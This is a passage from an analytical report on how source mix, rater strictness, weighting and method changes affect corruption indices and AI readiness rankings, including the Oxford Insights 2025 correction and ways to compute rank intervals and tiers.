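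Sources that cover only some countries complicate the baseline. The Sustainable Governance Indicators, for example, cover only EU and OECD members, so Denmark would look much closer to average than it is if it were compared only with their mean. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) describes how statisticians correct for this. They use the widely available sources to estimate the scores each source would have given the countries it skipped, calculate m and s from the completed set, and then discard the estimates. As a result, the African Development Bank's ratings can reorder African countries but can barely move the continent's average. Regional sources in the WGI have the same limit.

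Until 2012, Transparency International used only the order in which each source ranked the countries. If a source rated three countries 9, 8.9 and 2, the old method kept their order but not the fact that the top two were almost equal. The new method keeps the distances between ratings. Saisana and Saltelli (2012) audited it for the European Commission's research centre, at Transparency International's invitation, in *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment*. They point out that errors in different sources can offset one another only if the average keeps these distances. Because the method changed, scores from before 2012 cannot be compared with later ones.

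The published margin of error is 1.645 times the standard error on either side of the score, where

standard error = √((N − n) / (N − 1)) × σ / √n

N is 13, n is the number of sources that rate the country, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. If eight sources rate a country and their scores have a standard deviation of 8, the margin is ±3.0. It would be ±4.7 without the first term, which treats the 13 sources as all the raters there could be. That term halves the margin for a country with ten sources and reduces it to zero for a country with all 13, however much their scores differed. The margin is correct for estimating what the other CPI sources would have added, but it understates the uncertainty about whether a different, equally sensible group of raters would have given the same score.

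### When the mix of sources changes

Suppose three sources score a country at 40, 46 and 52. The average is 46. If the most lenient source stops covering the country, the other two average 43, a fall of three points with no change in the country. Transparency International would not publish a score from two sources, so this country would actually drop out of the index, but the arithmetic is the same for longer lists. Losing a source with score s from a group of n sources with average M changes the average by

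(M − s) / (n − 1)

With nine sources averaging 46, losing one at 52 lowers the score by 0.75, which rounding can turn into a whole point.

The list of sources has changed a good deal since 2012:

| Source | Who rates | Countries, 2012 edition | Countries, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | Bank economists | 53 | 54 |
| World Bank | Bank staff | 67 | 77 |
| Bertelsmann Transformation Index | Two experts per country | 128 | 137 |
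| Sustainable Governance Indicators | Two or more experts per country | 31 | 30 |
| Freedom House, Nations in Transit | Report authors and reviewers | 29 | 29 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Commercial analysts | 138 | 131 |
| Global Insight | Commercial analysts | 175 | 207 |
| PRS Group | Commercial analysts | 140 | 141 |
| IMD survey | Executives | 59 | 69 |
| Political and Economic Risk Consultancy | Mostly executives | 16 | 17 |
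| WEF Executive Opinion Survey | Executives | 147 | 116 |
| World Justice Project | Local experts | 97 | 143 |
| Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) | Country experts | not used | 179 |
| Bribe Payers Survey | Executives | 29 | not used |

Some totals are similar even though coverage changed a lot in between. The African Development Bank covered 37 countries in one edition of its ratings and 54 in the next, which added Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and 14 others. The Sustainable Governance Indicators went from 41 countries to 30, losing Chile, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey, among others. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2024* (2025) lists the same editions of both datasets as the 2025 index, so these changes affect comparisons of either year with 2023 but not of 2024 with 2025.

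Freedom House discontinued Nations in Transit in 2025, so Transparency International reused the 2024 report, which covers events up to the end of 2023. The CPI accepts only data from the previous two years, so the 29 countries in that report will probably lose a source soon. Transparency International lists six sources for Armenia, for example. If Nations in Transit rates Armenia six points below the average of the six, Armenia's score will rise by 1.2 points when that source is dropped.

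Lithuania's 2024 score was based on nine sources instead of ten because the WEF survey dropped out. Transparency International's *Technical Note on the Methodology* (2025) calls the missing survey typically one of the most critical for Lithuania. In the same edition, Transparency International began using the WEF's own country averages, which include extra data checks, and had to recalculate the baselines for every source. As a result, the Economist Intelligence Unit's unchanged rating of Lithuania went from 55 to 51 on the CPI scale, and Bertelsmann's unchanged rating went from 73 to 77. Transparency International maintains that Lithuania's total of 63 is still comparable back to 2012, because the new baselines are statistically consistent with the old ones overall. But a reader comparing the individual sources could mistake the effects of the recalculation for changes in how the two organizations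 rated Lithuania.

Individual sources have also driven changes that Transparency International presented as real. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The 2014 CPI Data Demonstrates Why, Even Post-2012, CPI Scores Cannot Be Compared Over Time* (2015) examines several of them. Afghanistan gained a new source that scored it well above its average. Mali's improvement was officially significant, but four of its six sources gave the same scores in both years, one rose by six points, and most of the change came from Global Insight. Global Anticorruption Blog attributed nearly all of the change in China's score between 2013 and 2014 to the loss of one favourable source and an unusually large movement in another.

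Coarse scales make such jumps more likely. Economist Intelligence Unit analysts rate corruption in whole numbers from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation of their ratings is about 1, moving a country by one step changes its rescaled score by 20 points. For a country with eight sources, that changes its CPI score by 2.5 points. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The New Corruption Perceptions Index Identifies Countries with Statistically Significant Changes* (2018) points out that a source can also change its standards without telling anyone. In that case, keeping the same list of sources isn't enough to make a country's scores comparable over time.

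Transparency International now tests changes more strictly. It divides the difference between two years' scores by the pooled standard deviation of the sources, and calls the change significant only if a 90 percent interval around the result excludes zero. With eight sources in each year and a standard deviation of 8, a score has to move by about seven points to count as significant. The test treats the two years' sources as unrelated samples, although most of the sources are the same in both years, so it probably misses some small changes on which they all agree.

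### How much the mix matters

Transparency International's FAQ, *Corruption Perceptions Index*, defends comparing countries rated by different sources. All 13 sources correlate highly with one another, and the European Commission's auditors found that the number and mix of sources do not meaningfully affect the score.

The 2012 audit supports much of this. Saisana and Saltelli found no relationship between a country's score and the number of sources behind it. They also removed each source in turn for countries that had at least four. The largest shift was four places or fewer for three-quarters of these countries, and more for the rest. The most influential sources included the African Development Bank and the WEF survey, whose coverage has since changed a lot. According to Transparency International, a second audit by Alvarez Diaz, Saisana and colleagues (2018) also found the index coherent.

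The CPI's sources agree more closely on rich countries than on poor ones. In Saisana and Saltelli's data, the WEF and IMD surveys of executives have a rank correlation of 0.94 across 59 countries. The correlation is only 0.39 between the WEF survey and the African Development Bank across 40 African countries, and 0.34 between the WEF survey and the World Bank across 48 mostly poor countries. Part of this gap arises because scores vary less within these groups, which lowers the correlations. Even so, a CPI score in Africa depends more on who rated the country, and Africa is where coverage has changed most.

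Adding sources to the Corruption Perceptions Index would reduce the influence of each one. Jansky and Li (2021) examined five possible additions, rejected one for its irregular country coverage and concluded that the other four would improve the index. But two of those four are published only every three years, so adding them could make the list of sources less stable.

### Different raters, different standards

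The mix matters because some kinds of raters are stricter than others. *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?* (Hawken and Munck, 2011) examined 23 corruption indicators for 210 countries and territories between 1996 and 2007. It sorted the indicators into five classes by who did the rating, then compared each pair of classes using only the countries and years that both had rated. Commercial risk analysts were the strictest, followed by experts working for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), then business executives. Development bank staff and the general public were the most lenient, with no detectable difference between them.

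The gaps were too large to be ordinary noise. Hawken and Munck estimated that by comparing three development banks that use the same guidelines, whose average ratings differed by 1.5 to 3.0 percent of the scale. Commercial analysts and development bank staff differed by 14.7 percent. The classes also differed in which regions they favoured:

| Class of rater | Average score (0 to 1, higher is cleaner) | Relatively lenient towards | Relatively harsh towards |
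|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial risk analysts | 0.35 | Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand | Post-Soviet states, Latin America, South-East Asia |
| Business executives | 0.44 | Post-Soviet states, Middle East and North Africa | South, South-East and East Asia |
| Development bank staff | 0.48 | East Asia, Latin America | No region consistently |
| NGO experts | 0.50 | Caribbean, South Asia, Eastern Europe and the Baltics | Post-Soviet states |
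| General public | 0.50 | South-East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa | East Asia, Caribbean, Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand |

The averages in the table come from the 250 cases that all five classes rated. In that smaller set, NGO experts are as lenient as the public, but in the paired comparisons they are the second strictest class, so their rank depends on the sample. Commercial analysts are the strictest in both.

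Hawken and Munck then gave every country the same score from each class of rater and recalculated the CPI with the sources Transparency International had used. Every country should have received the same result every year, but the average fell from 0.432 in 2002 to 0.402 in 2006. That is a drop of three points on a 100-point scale, and it looks like rising corruption. With the World Bank's sources and weights, the average rose from 0.382 in 1998 to 0.415 in 2006. Both trends came entirely from changes in the mix of raters.

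This exercise overstates the problem for the current CPI. Rescaling every source to a worldwide mean of 45 removes the effect of a source being equally strict everywhere, so the 14.7 percent gap no longer matters in itself. Rescaling does not remove regional differences in strictness. If NGO experts still rate post-Soviet states harshly, Armenia's score will rise when it loses Nations in Transit as a source, and the score of a country that loses its survey of executives will fall. The data are nearly twenty years old, so the direction of change for any one country is a guess.

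The choice of raters can also change research findings. Hawken and Munck reviewed 76 articles in economics journals. When the articles tested a hypothesis with more than one corruption dataset, the effect changed sign in 28 percent of tests and its statistical significance changed in 60 percent.

### Perceived and experienced corruption

Transparency International argues that it has to rely on perceptions because corruption is hidden and comes to light only through scandals and prosecutions. It adds that experts' views generally correlate highly with citizens' reports of bribery in its own survey, the Global Corruption Barometer. Hawken and Munck cite three studies (by Mocan, Donchev and Ujhelyi, and Olken) that found differences between perceptions and more objective measures of corruption.

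Both can be true, because two measures can correlate highly worldwide and still disagree about neighbours. The two also cover different things. Citizens know whether a clerk or a police officer asked them for money, while the CPI's experts also judge the diversion of public funds and the capture of the state by private interests. A country with honest clerks and rigged contracts should therefore do well in surveys of citizens and badly on the CPI. The measures may also disagree because citizens are unwilling to admit to an interviewer that they paid.

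Perceptions can also change late. Mungiu-Pippidi and Dadašov (2016), in *Measuring Control of Corruption by a New Index of Public Integrity*, note that the World Bank's corruption scores for Greece, Spain, Italy and Portugal worsened after the financial crisis, possibly because raters reassessed what they had overlooked before. Indonesia's corruption indicators had been improving but worsened after the 1997 crisis. Kaufmann and colleagues found no systematic evidence that scores behave this way, so these examples are suggestive at most, but they are still a reason for caution about a one-year change. Moldova's prime minister did not show that caution in October 2015, when he cited the country's lack of progress on the CPI to justify replacing the head of the anti-corruption agency.

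The argument from secrecy applies only partly to AI governance. A statute, a published strategy and a regulator's budget are public, so an index's compilers can check them without asking anyone's opinion. The regulator's enforcement of the statute and the systems the security services use are harder to observe, which makes them more like corruption.

### Desk researchers, local experts and officials

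Most AI governance indices use only one kind of rater, so they avoid the CPI's changing mix of raters but cannot average in ratings from another kind. Their likely errors depend on who does the rating.

**Central desk researchers.** A small team that reads documents from every country, as for the policy items in the Oxford index, can apply one rule everywhere. Its main weakness is visibility bias, especially against documents not in English. Borderline cases are another, such as whether a draft counts as a strategy. The usual check is double coding, in which two people score the same items separately and the publisher reports how often they agree. Because two coders would sometimes agree by luck, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

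κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90 percent of items and each credits countries with 80 percent of them. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69, much less impressive than 90 percent. Double coding reveals carelessness and vague rules, but it reveals overlooked documents only if one coder reads the local language.

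An AI model can act as a cheap second coder. In mid-2025 the team behind the Global Data Barometer, which assesses how countries govern and publish data, gave a language model the data protection laws of 34 countries. The model's answers matched the human experts' about 62 percent of the time. Some mismatches were the experts' mistakes, such as overlooking clauses in long documents. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a weaker one helps decide which answers a person should recheck.

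**Local experts.** The Global Index on Responsible AI and the Global Data Barometer recruit researchers in each country, who know the language and where to look for evidence. The Barometer also publishes the documents behind every answer. But with only one expert per country, readers can't tell whether a high score, such as Kyrgyzstan's on the responsible AI index, reflects good governance or generous scoring.

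Several CPI sources try to reduce this problem. Bertelsmann usually pairs a foreign expert with a local one, has the second expert rate the country independently, and then has coordinators compare scores within and between regions. World Bank staff first rate a small representative sample of countries together and use those ratings as reference points for the rest. Freedom House sends drafts to regional reviewers, and its authors can dispute a revision of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. These reviews can catch an obviously odd score, but reviewers may also move a surprising but correct score towards the country's reputation.

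Bridge raters, who score more than one country, provide a more direct test. Suppose Ana gives country A 60 points and Ben gives country B 50. Both also score country C from the same translated file, and Ana gives it 55 and Ben 40. Ben is 15 points stricter, so B would score 65 by Ana's standard and move ahead of A. This correction assumes that Ben is equally strict towards B and C, but Hawken and Munck's regional results give some reason to doubt this.

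The AI maturity scores in the OECD's Digital Government Index depend on what governments tell the OECD about their strategies, oversight bodies, transparency rules and uses of AI. Officials have information that outsiders lack, but they also have a reason to answer generously, and two ministries may disagree on whether a simple chatbot counts as AI. Outsiders can easily check some answers, such as whether a government has an open register of algorithms, as 6 of 36 OECD governments report. They would find it much harder to check the claims of the 13 governments that report using AI in policymaking. A publisher could ask for a document behind each "yes" and have outsiders examine a random sample.

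Governments can also decline to answer. Germany and the United States are missing from this survey's 2025 data, so a ranking based on it cannot show where the United States, which leads the Oxford index, stands. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) also compares 33 countries in 2023 with 36 in 2025, when Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland joined. The number using AI in internal processes rose from 23 of 33 to 31 of 36. Even if all three newcomers use it, at least 28 of the original 33 now do, so the increase is real if the answers are accurate. The number using AI in policymaking rose from 11 of 33 to 13 of 36, but this may not be a real increase, because the number among the original 33 could be anywhere from 10 to 13.

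Self-reports are most convincing when they go against the government's interest. Switzerland was one of three OECD members without a strategy for AI in government in 2023 and 2024, the period the survey covered, though it had published one by 2025. The lack of a strategy then is consistent with Switzerland's low Policy Capacity score from Oxford.

### Estimating each expert's thresholds

The most developed remedy for differences between raters comes from V-Dem, a political science project based at the University of Gothenburg. Typically at least five experts answer each question that requires judgement, and the project has recruited more than 4,200. Its statistical model allows each expert to use the answer scale differently. In simplified form,

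P(expert r answers k or higher) = Φ(βᵣ z − τᵣₖ)

Here z is the country's true level on the question, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. βᵣ measures how closely expert r's answers follow the true level, so unreliable experts count for less. The threshold τᵣₖ is how high the true level must be before expert r is more likely than not to answer k or higher.

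Suppose the answers run from 0 to 3, a country's true level is 0.4, and two experts are equally reliable, with β = 1. The strict expert's threshold for answering at least 2 is 0.8, and the generous expert's is 0. The strict expert then has a Φ(−0.4), or 34 percent, probability of answering 2 or higher, and the generous expert has a 66 percent probability. A 2 from the strict expert is therefore stronger evidence that the country's true level is high, but a simple average would treat the two experts' answers as equal.

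The model estimates thresholds from the ratings of experts who cover several countries, as Ben and Ana did, and from anchoring vignettes. For experts who rate only one country, it assumes that their thresholds resemble those of other experts on the same country, and that each country's experts broadly resemble experts elsewhere. This moves the estimate for an unusual expert closer to those for colleagues, but if all of a country's experts are generous in the same way and none has rated another country, most of that generosity stays in the country's score. Experts who rate a second country may also know it less well and rely on its reputation.

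V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate and advises treating a difference as reliable when two ranges don't overlap. The ranges reflect disagreement among experts and uncertainty about their thresholds, but not facts that every expert missed. V-Dem also re-estimates past years with each release. The CPI uses only the newest value, so a country's V-Dem component can move between two editions partly because the model's estimates about the experts have changed.

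An AI governance index with one local expert per country cannot use this model as it stands. Five experts in each of the 135 countries on the responsible AI index would mean 675 people, and the index had a little over 150 researchers for its second edition. It would take fewer people to have every expert also score the same two or three anonymised country files, which would let the publisher estimate each expert's strictness directly. Having each expert score only a neighbouring country instead would be less accurate, because countries would be compared through a chain of neighbours and the errors add up along it. If each link has the same error, comparing two countries ten links apart has about three times the error of a single link, so comparisons between countries in different regions would be the least accurate.

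## How far ranks move when data, weights or methods change

Mistakes by raters and researchers matter to someone using a ranking only if they change the order. This can be tested with Oxford Insights' 2025 ranking, which it published in December and replaced in January 2026. The first version contained what Iida and colleagues call "incorrect scores and rankings", in a footnote that doesn't say what went wrong. The countries had not changed in those few weeks, and the totals in both versions fit the same formula, so the differences come from the data alone.

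### The corrected edition

Press reports from December still give the old ranks of 34 countries. Of these, 24 changed rank in January, and ten of them moved by four places or more. The journalist Cruz listed 17 countries in East and South-East Asia, the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais listed the top five and several Arab states, and ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* covered Canada and parts of eastern Europe.

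| Country | December rank | January rank | December score | January score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 57 | 45 | | 59.98 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | 57.76 | 60.51 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 19 | 66.87 | 69.86 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 | | 76.89 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 | | 56.70 |
| France | 3 | 2 | 77.27 | 80.81 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 | 77.64 | 77.75 |
| Egypt | 51 | 52 | 57.53 | 59.10 |
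| China | 6 | 8 | about 75.5 | 76.27 |
| Estonia | 19 | 21 | 68.96 | 69.56 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 | | 59.87 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 | 34.38 | 34.26 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 | | 64.81 |

(The January scores combine the published pillar scores using weights worked out below.)

Cruz reported that the Philippines had climbed seven places since 2024. The correction then moved it up another six. It also put the Philippines three places ahead of Indonesia, which had been seven places ahead in December. Most of the Philippine gain comes from the Governance pillar, which rose from 70.84 to 83.34. Because the rise is exactly 12.50, it looks as if a single checklist item had been scored wrongly.

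Egypt, China and Estonia all gained points but lost places because other countries gained more. For the 16 countries with both totals, the correction raised scores by 1.4 points on average. Ranks changed because the corrections varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points; a uniform rise would have left every rank the same.

An uneven correction of about a point changes ranks much more where scores are close together. In January the 17 countries from 40th place (Serbia) to 56th (Argentina) are within 2.7 points of one another. Lebanon fell four places when it lost 0.12 points and the countries ranked near it gained. The United States, 7.6 points ahead of France, would have stayed first after any of these corrections.

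### What the weights do

Iida and colleagues do not state how much each pillar counts, but the weights can be recovered. Five totals have appeared in print next to, or matching, a full set of pillar scores: December's for the Philippines and Lebanon, and January's for India, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, which come from The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. Together with the condition that the weights add up to 100 percent, they are just enough to find six unknowns:

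total = 0.25 × AI Infrastructure + 0.25 × Development and Diffusion + 0.15 × Governance + 0.15 × Public Sector Adoption + 0.10 × Policy Capacity + 0.10 × Resilience

This formula gives all five totals to the second decimal, and it also puts the first 58 countries in exactly the published order.

Half of the score therefore depends on infrastructure and the AI industry, and only a quarter on Policy Capacity and Governance, the two pillars closest to governing AI. These weights are defensible for an index about harnessing AI to benefit the public, but the equal weights Oxford Insights used in 2024 are just as defensible. The table shows where the published top fifteen and Estonia would rank if the six pillars had equal weights, first with an ordinary average and then with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores.

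| Country | Published score | Published rank | Equal weights | Equal weights, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 80.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 77.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| South Korea | 76.9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 76.8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Singapore | 76.4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| China | 76.3 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Australia | 75.7 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
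| Norway | 74.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Denmark | 74.7 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Canada | 74.7 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Spain | 74.2 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Japan | 72.2 | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| Saudi Arabia | 71.6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Estonia | 69.6 | 21 | 14 | 18 |

The same thirteen countries fill the first thirteen places each time, but their order after the United Kingdom depends on the method. Denmark gains six places under equal weights because it has the highest Resilience score of any country and middling infrastructure. China drops four places because equal weights reduce the importance of infrastructure and the AI industry, where its scores are second only to those of the United States. It is in the top ten of the published table but not under either alternative.

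Very small changes in weights can reorder countries with close scores. If one percentage point of weight moved from AI Infrastructure to Resilience, Denmark would pass Norway. Equal weights can reverse larger leads too, turning Switzerland's six-point lead over Serbia into a half-point deficit. Among the 17 countries ranked 40th to 56th, equal weights would move Argentina from last to seventh and Viet Nam from sixth to fifteenth.

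The American lead is much harder to overturn. France scores higher on Governance, Public Sector Adoption and Resilience, but it would come first only if those three pillars made up about 70 percent of the total weight, compared with 40 percent now.

A geometric mean has a more drastic effect at the bottom of the table, where the eighteen countries that score zero for Policy Capacity, including Bolivia, would all tie for last place. Adding a constant to every score first would prevent the tie, but the ranks would then also depend on the size of the constant.

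### A new question and a new scale

Oxford Insights also changed its method between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues cite substantial evidence of Chinese strength, including research output equal to that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and models that rival Western ones at much lower cost.

Much of that strength already existed in 2024, though, when the index covered only AI in public services. The broader 2025 edition gives half its weight to pillars on which China does exceptionally well. Four of the fifteen places depend on that weighting, as the equal-weight ranking shows. Some of the rest may come from changes in the indicators. Earlier editions marked countries down for weak accountability, as measured by the WGI. If the new edition has dropped that indicator, China would rise even if nothing in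 the country had changed.

Kazakhstan is a similar case. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes the country's 16-place rise to 60th to stronger policies and infrastructure. The Astana Times compares the corrected rank of 58th with 72nd in the 2023 edition. Together, these figures show that Kazakhstan fell from 72nd to 76th under the old method, then rose 18 places when the method changed. Kazakhstan passed an AI law and opened a supercomputer in 2025, so part of the rise is probably real.

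The published change in a score across a break like this has two components:

published change = (new method, 2025 − new method, 2024) + (new method, 2024 − old method, 2024)

When an index changes its method between editions, the change in a country's score combines the country's progress, as the new method measures it, with the effect of changing the method. The method effect would be there even if nothing in the country had changed. Egypt's score rose from 55.6 in 2024 to 59.1 in the corrected 2025 edition. If the new method had given Egypt 58.0 for 2024, 1.1 points of that rise would be progress and 2.4 would come from the method. If it had given Egypt 60.0, the country would have declined by 0.9 points.

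To separate real change from the effect of the new method, Oxford Insights would have to rescore 2024 with the 2025 indicators and weights, as the World Bank did for the WGI back to 1996. Much of this is feasible, because strategies and laws have dates and statistics such as broadband subscriptions exist for past years. It is harder to establish which AI systems a ministry was running a year ago. Researchers would also have to ignore documents published since then and count older ones that they missed at the time. Rescoring even a sample of 30 or 40 countries would show how much of a typical rise comes from the method.

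Publishers who don't show how far their ranks move when data, weights or methods change invite suspicion. The best-known example is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries on how easy they made it to run a firm. The Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to undermine Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. The Center for Global Development's *Chart of the Week #3* found the alleged conspiracy implausible but did not find the numbers credible either. The Center published its data and code so that others could repeat the calculation.

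### Varying many choices at once

Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. In 2005 the statisticians Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out a more thorough procedure and applied it to a UN index of technological achievement. The analyst lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently, such as the weights, the rescaling formula, the treatment of missing data and the kind of average. A computer then picks a random option for each choice, calculates the whole ranking and repeats this thousands of times. This Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution of ranks for each country.

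Sensitivity analysis then divides the variation among the choices. For each choice the analyst calculates

S = variance of the average rank under each option / total variance of the rank

Denmark is a small example with two choices, each with two options:

| Denmark's rank | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford's weights | 11 | 13 |
| Equal weights | 5 | 7 |

Denmark's four ranks average 9 and have a variance of 10. The average rank is 12 with Oxford's weights and 6 with equal weights. The variance between those two averages is 9, so weights account for 90 percent of the variation in Denmark's rank. The choice of averaging method, with mean ranks of 8 and 10, accounts for the other 10 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no variation due to interaction between the two choices.

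Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, did something similar with the weights in Tortoise Media's 2023 AI index, which ranks 62 countries by combining seven scores. Research counts for 26 percent, commercial ventures for 24 percent and government strategy for only 4 percent. Tortoise set these weights partly by how complete the data were, although complete data make an indicator more trustworthy without making it more important.

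Campello and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights and recorded how often each country took each rank. These frequencies estimate the probability that a country holds a given rank when the right weights are unknown. To produce a single ranking, they placed one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half of the simulations.

The United States, China and Singapore kept the first three places. The United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th, Germany rose from 8th to 5th, and Japan and the Netherlands replaced Israel and Switzerland in the top ten. Most countries had a low probability of holding the exact rank that Tortoise gave them. In a separate test, Canada and South Korea swapped places when the weight of infrastructure rose from 0.11 to 0.12 and that of operating environment fell from 0.06 to 0.05.

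Completely random weights sometimes make government strategy the most important part of a country's AI capacity, which few people believe it is. Campello and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance. The United Kingdom then held 4th place, but Canada still fell from 5th to 7th and South Korea from 6th to 9th. So the United Kingdom's rank depends on accepting that research and commercial activity matter most, while Canada's and South Korea's ranks depend on Tortoise's exact weights.

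They also report that about 30 percent of all country pairs changed order under fully random weights, which is a lot given that the two lists share eight of their top ten countries. If the figure is right, most of the reordering happened further down the table, where scores are closer together.

Publishers can run such tests themselves. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, which covers 120 countries, reports 14 tests, including different rescaling, five ways of handling missing data, other weights and a geometric mean. The country ranked first in the published index stays first in only five of them. In the other nine, first place goes to one of three countries that are second or joint third in the published index. The scores in all 14 tests correlate strongly with the published scores, so, as with the WGI, a high correlation across the whole table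 does not rule out changes at the top.

The ranks changed most when the Blavatnik School used only the indicators with nearly complete data. That left 23 of 86 metrics and a much narrower definition of public administration, so the result is partly a test of a different index. Ranks in AI readiness indices with wide coverage may still be sensitive to missing data, because a publisher that includes 195 countries has to accept more gaps.

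### From scores to rank intervals

Simulations of weights treat the scores themselves as exact. In *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009) estimated how uncertain the scores are. They re-estimated Doing Business, the UN's Human Development Index and Freedom House's ratings with a Bayesian model that treats the indicators as imperfect measures of an unobserved quantity. The model produces many plausible sets of scores, and ranking the countries within each set gives a range of ranks for every country. They concluded that ranking every adjacent country is "a rather courageous activity".

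Moene said in the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* that it was almost impossible to separate the countries from one another. The university reports that the World Bank now presents its rankings with slightly less certainty as a result.

The model that Høyland and colleagues used, like the one behind the WGI, treats every indicator as a signal of the same thing, which suits AI readiness poorly. Rank intervals do not need that assumption, only a standard error for each score. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that calculates them and apply it to the PISA ranking of school systems. The logic is to compare one country with every other and count the clear differences:

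best possible rank = 1 + number of countries clearly ahead

worst possible rank = number of countries − number of countries clearly behind

The test for a "clear" difference between countries depends on the claim. Comparing two countries chosen in advance means allowing for error in only one comparison. An interval for Egypt's rank among 195 countries involves 194 comparisons, and some of them will look clear by chance, so each one has to pass a stricter test. Chetverikov and colleagues call this interval a marginal confidence set. A simultaneous set covers the ranks of all the countries at once and requires an even stricter test.

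Oxford Insights publishes no standard errors, but the January correction gives a rough estimate of them. If the corrected scores still contain independent errors as large as those removed, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two countries would have a standard error of 1.1 × √2, or 1.56 points. Two countries chosen in advance would then need to be 2.6 points apart to differ clearly at the 90 percent level. The gap would need to be 5.4 points when comparing one country with all the others and 7.1 points when comparing all possible pairs. These larger thresholds come from dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which is slightly overcautious.

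| Country | Published rank | Range at 2.6 points, no correction | Range at 5.4 points, one country against all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 8 | 3 to 13 | 2 to 16 |
| Denmark | 11 | 4 to 14 | 3 to 23 |
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 14 to 24 | 5 to 27 |
| Philippines | 43 | 36 to 56 | 29 to 64 |
| Egypt | 52 | 39 to 60 | 33 to 65 |

The last column is the right one for judging a country's world rank. Egypt could be anywhere in a band of 33 places. Its lead over South Africa is more certain, because that is a single comparison and the gap is 5.2 points. Equal weights would widen the gap to about ten points.

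These intervals are probably too narrow. The estimate uses only the 16 countries that journalists happened to report, and a correction by the publisher's team would miss documents the team had never seen. The intervals also don't account for the choice of weights.

### How many tiers

The same thresholds can divide the table into tiers, with each new tier beginning at the first country more than 7.1 points below the leader of the current one. The eleven resulting tiers begin at places 1, 2, 14, 31, 57, 73, 93, 117, 141, 174 and 194. The United States is alone in the first tier, and the second contains France and the eleven countries that stay between 3rd and 13th place under every method tried above.

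Countries in neighbouring tiers may be indistinguishable, because the borders between tiers do not fall at gaps in the scores. Spain, 13th, and Japan, 14th, are in different tiers but only two points apart, so a small error in either score could put them in the same tier. Countries two or more tiers apart always differ by more than 7.1 points, so France is clearly ahead of Taiwan, which is in the fourth tier.

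The table can support at most eleven tiers, because that count accepts Oxford's weights as given. Switching to equal weights changes countries' scores unevenly, and the changes have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points both in the top fifteen and among the countries from 40th to 56th. Adding that to the data error raises the threshold for all pairs to about 12 points and leaves about seven tiers. Even the United States' lead over France is smaller than that, although it came first under every method in the top-fifteen table. Below first place, a reader who knows only that one country ranks five or ten places above another usually cannot tell which would rank higher under a different reasonable method.

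## Which policy uses the evidence supports

Whether a score is good enough depends on its use. A ministry checking whether its country lacks an audit rule for AI needs one correct entry about that country. A donor that funds the highest scorers needs scores that mean the same thing in every country and a ranking that would stay the same if scores were off by a few points.

| Use | What must be true | What the evidence supports |
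|---|---|---|
| Publicising a rank | The index measures what the announcement claims, and the announcement claims only a position | A broad position, but rarely an exact place |
| Setting a national target by rank | The rank depends mainly on the country's own useful actions | Not supported |
| Allocating aid or investment | Scores mean the same for all candidates, errors at the cut-off are small, and the score predicts how well the money will work | Not shown for any AI index; for the WGI, at most a first screen |
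| Comparing close peers | The index treats the peers alike, and the gap is larger than the error | Supported when both hold |
| Finding gaps from single indicators | The entry for one country is correct | Supported after a local check |
| Tracking one country over time | The items, method and kind of rater stay the same | Supported for large changes in the WGI, not for the Oxford index from 2024 to 2025 |
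| Using scores in research | The errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the score adds something to national income | Supported for broad differences between countries, not for effects specific to AI |

### Announcements and targets

Announcements tend to go wrong when they explain a rank. *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), a page from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), attributes the country's top-ten rank in private AI investment to support from its leaders. The rank may be right, but private investment also depends on the size of the economy and on investors' plans, and a rank cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of policy.

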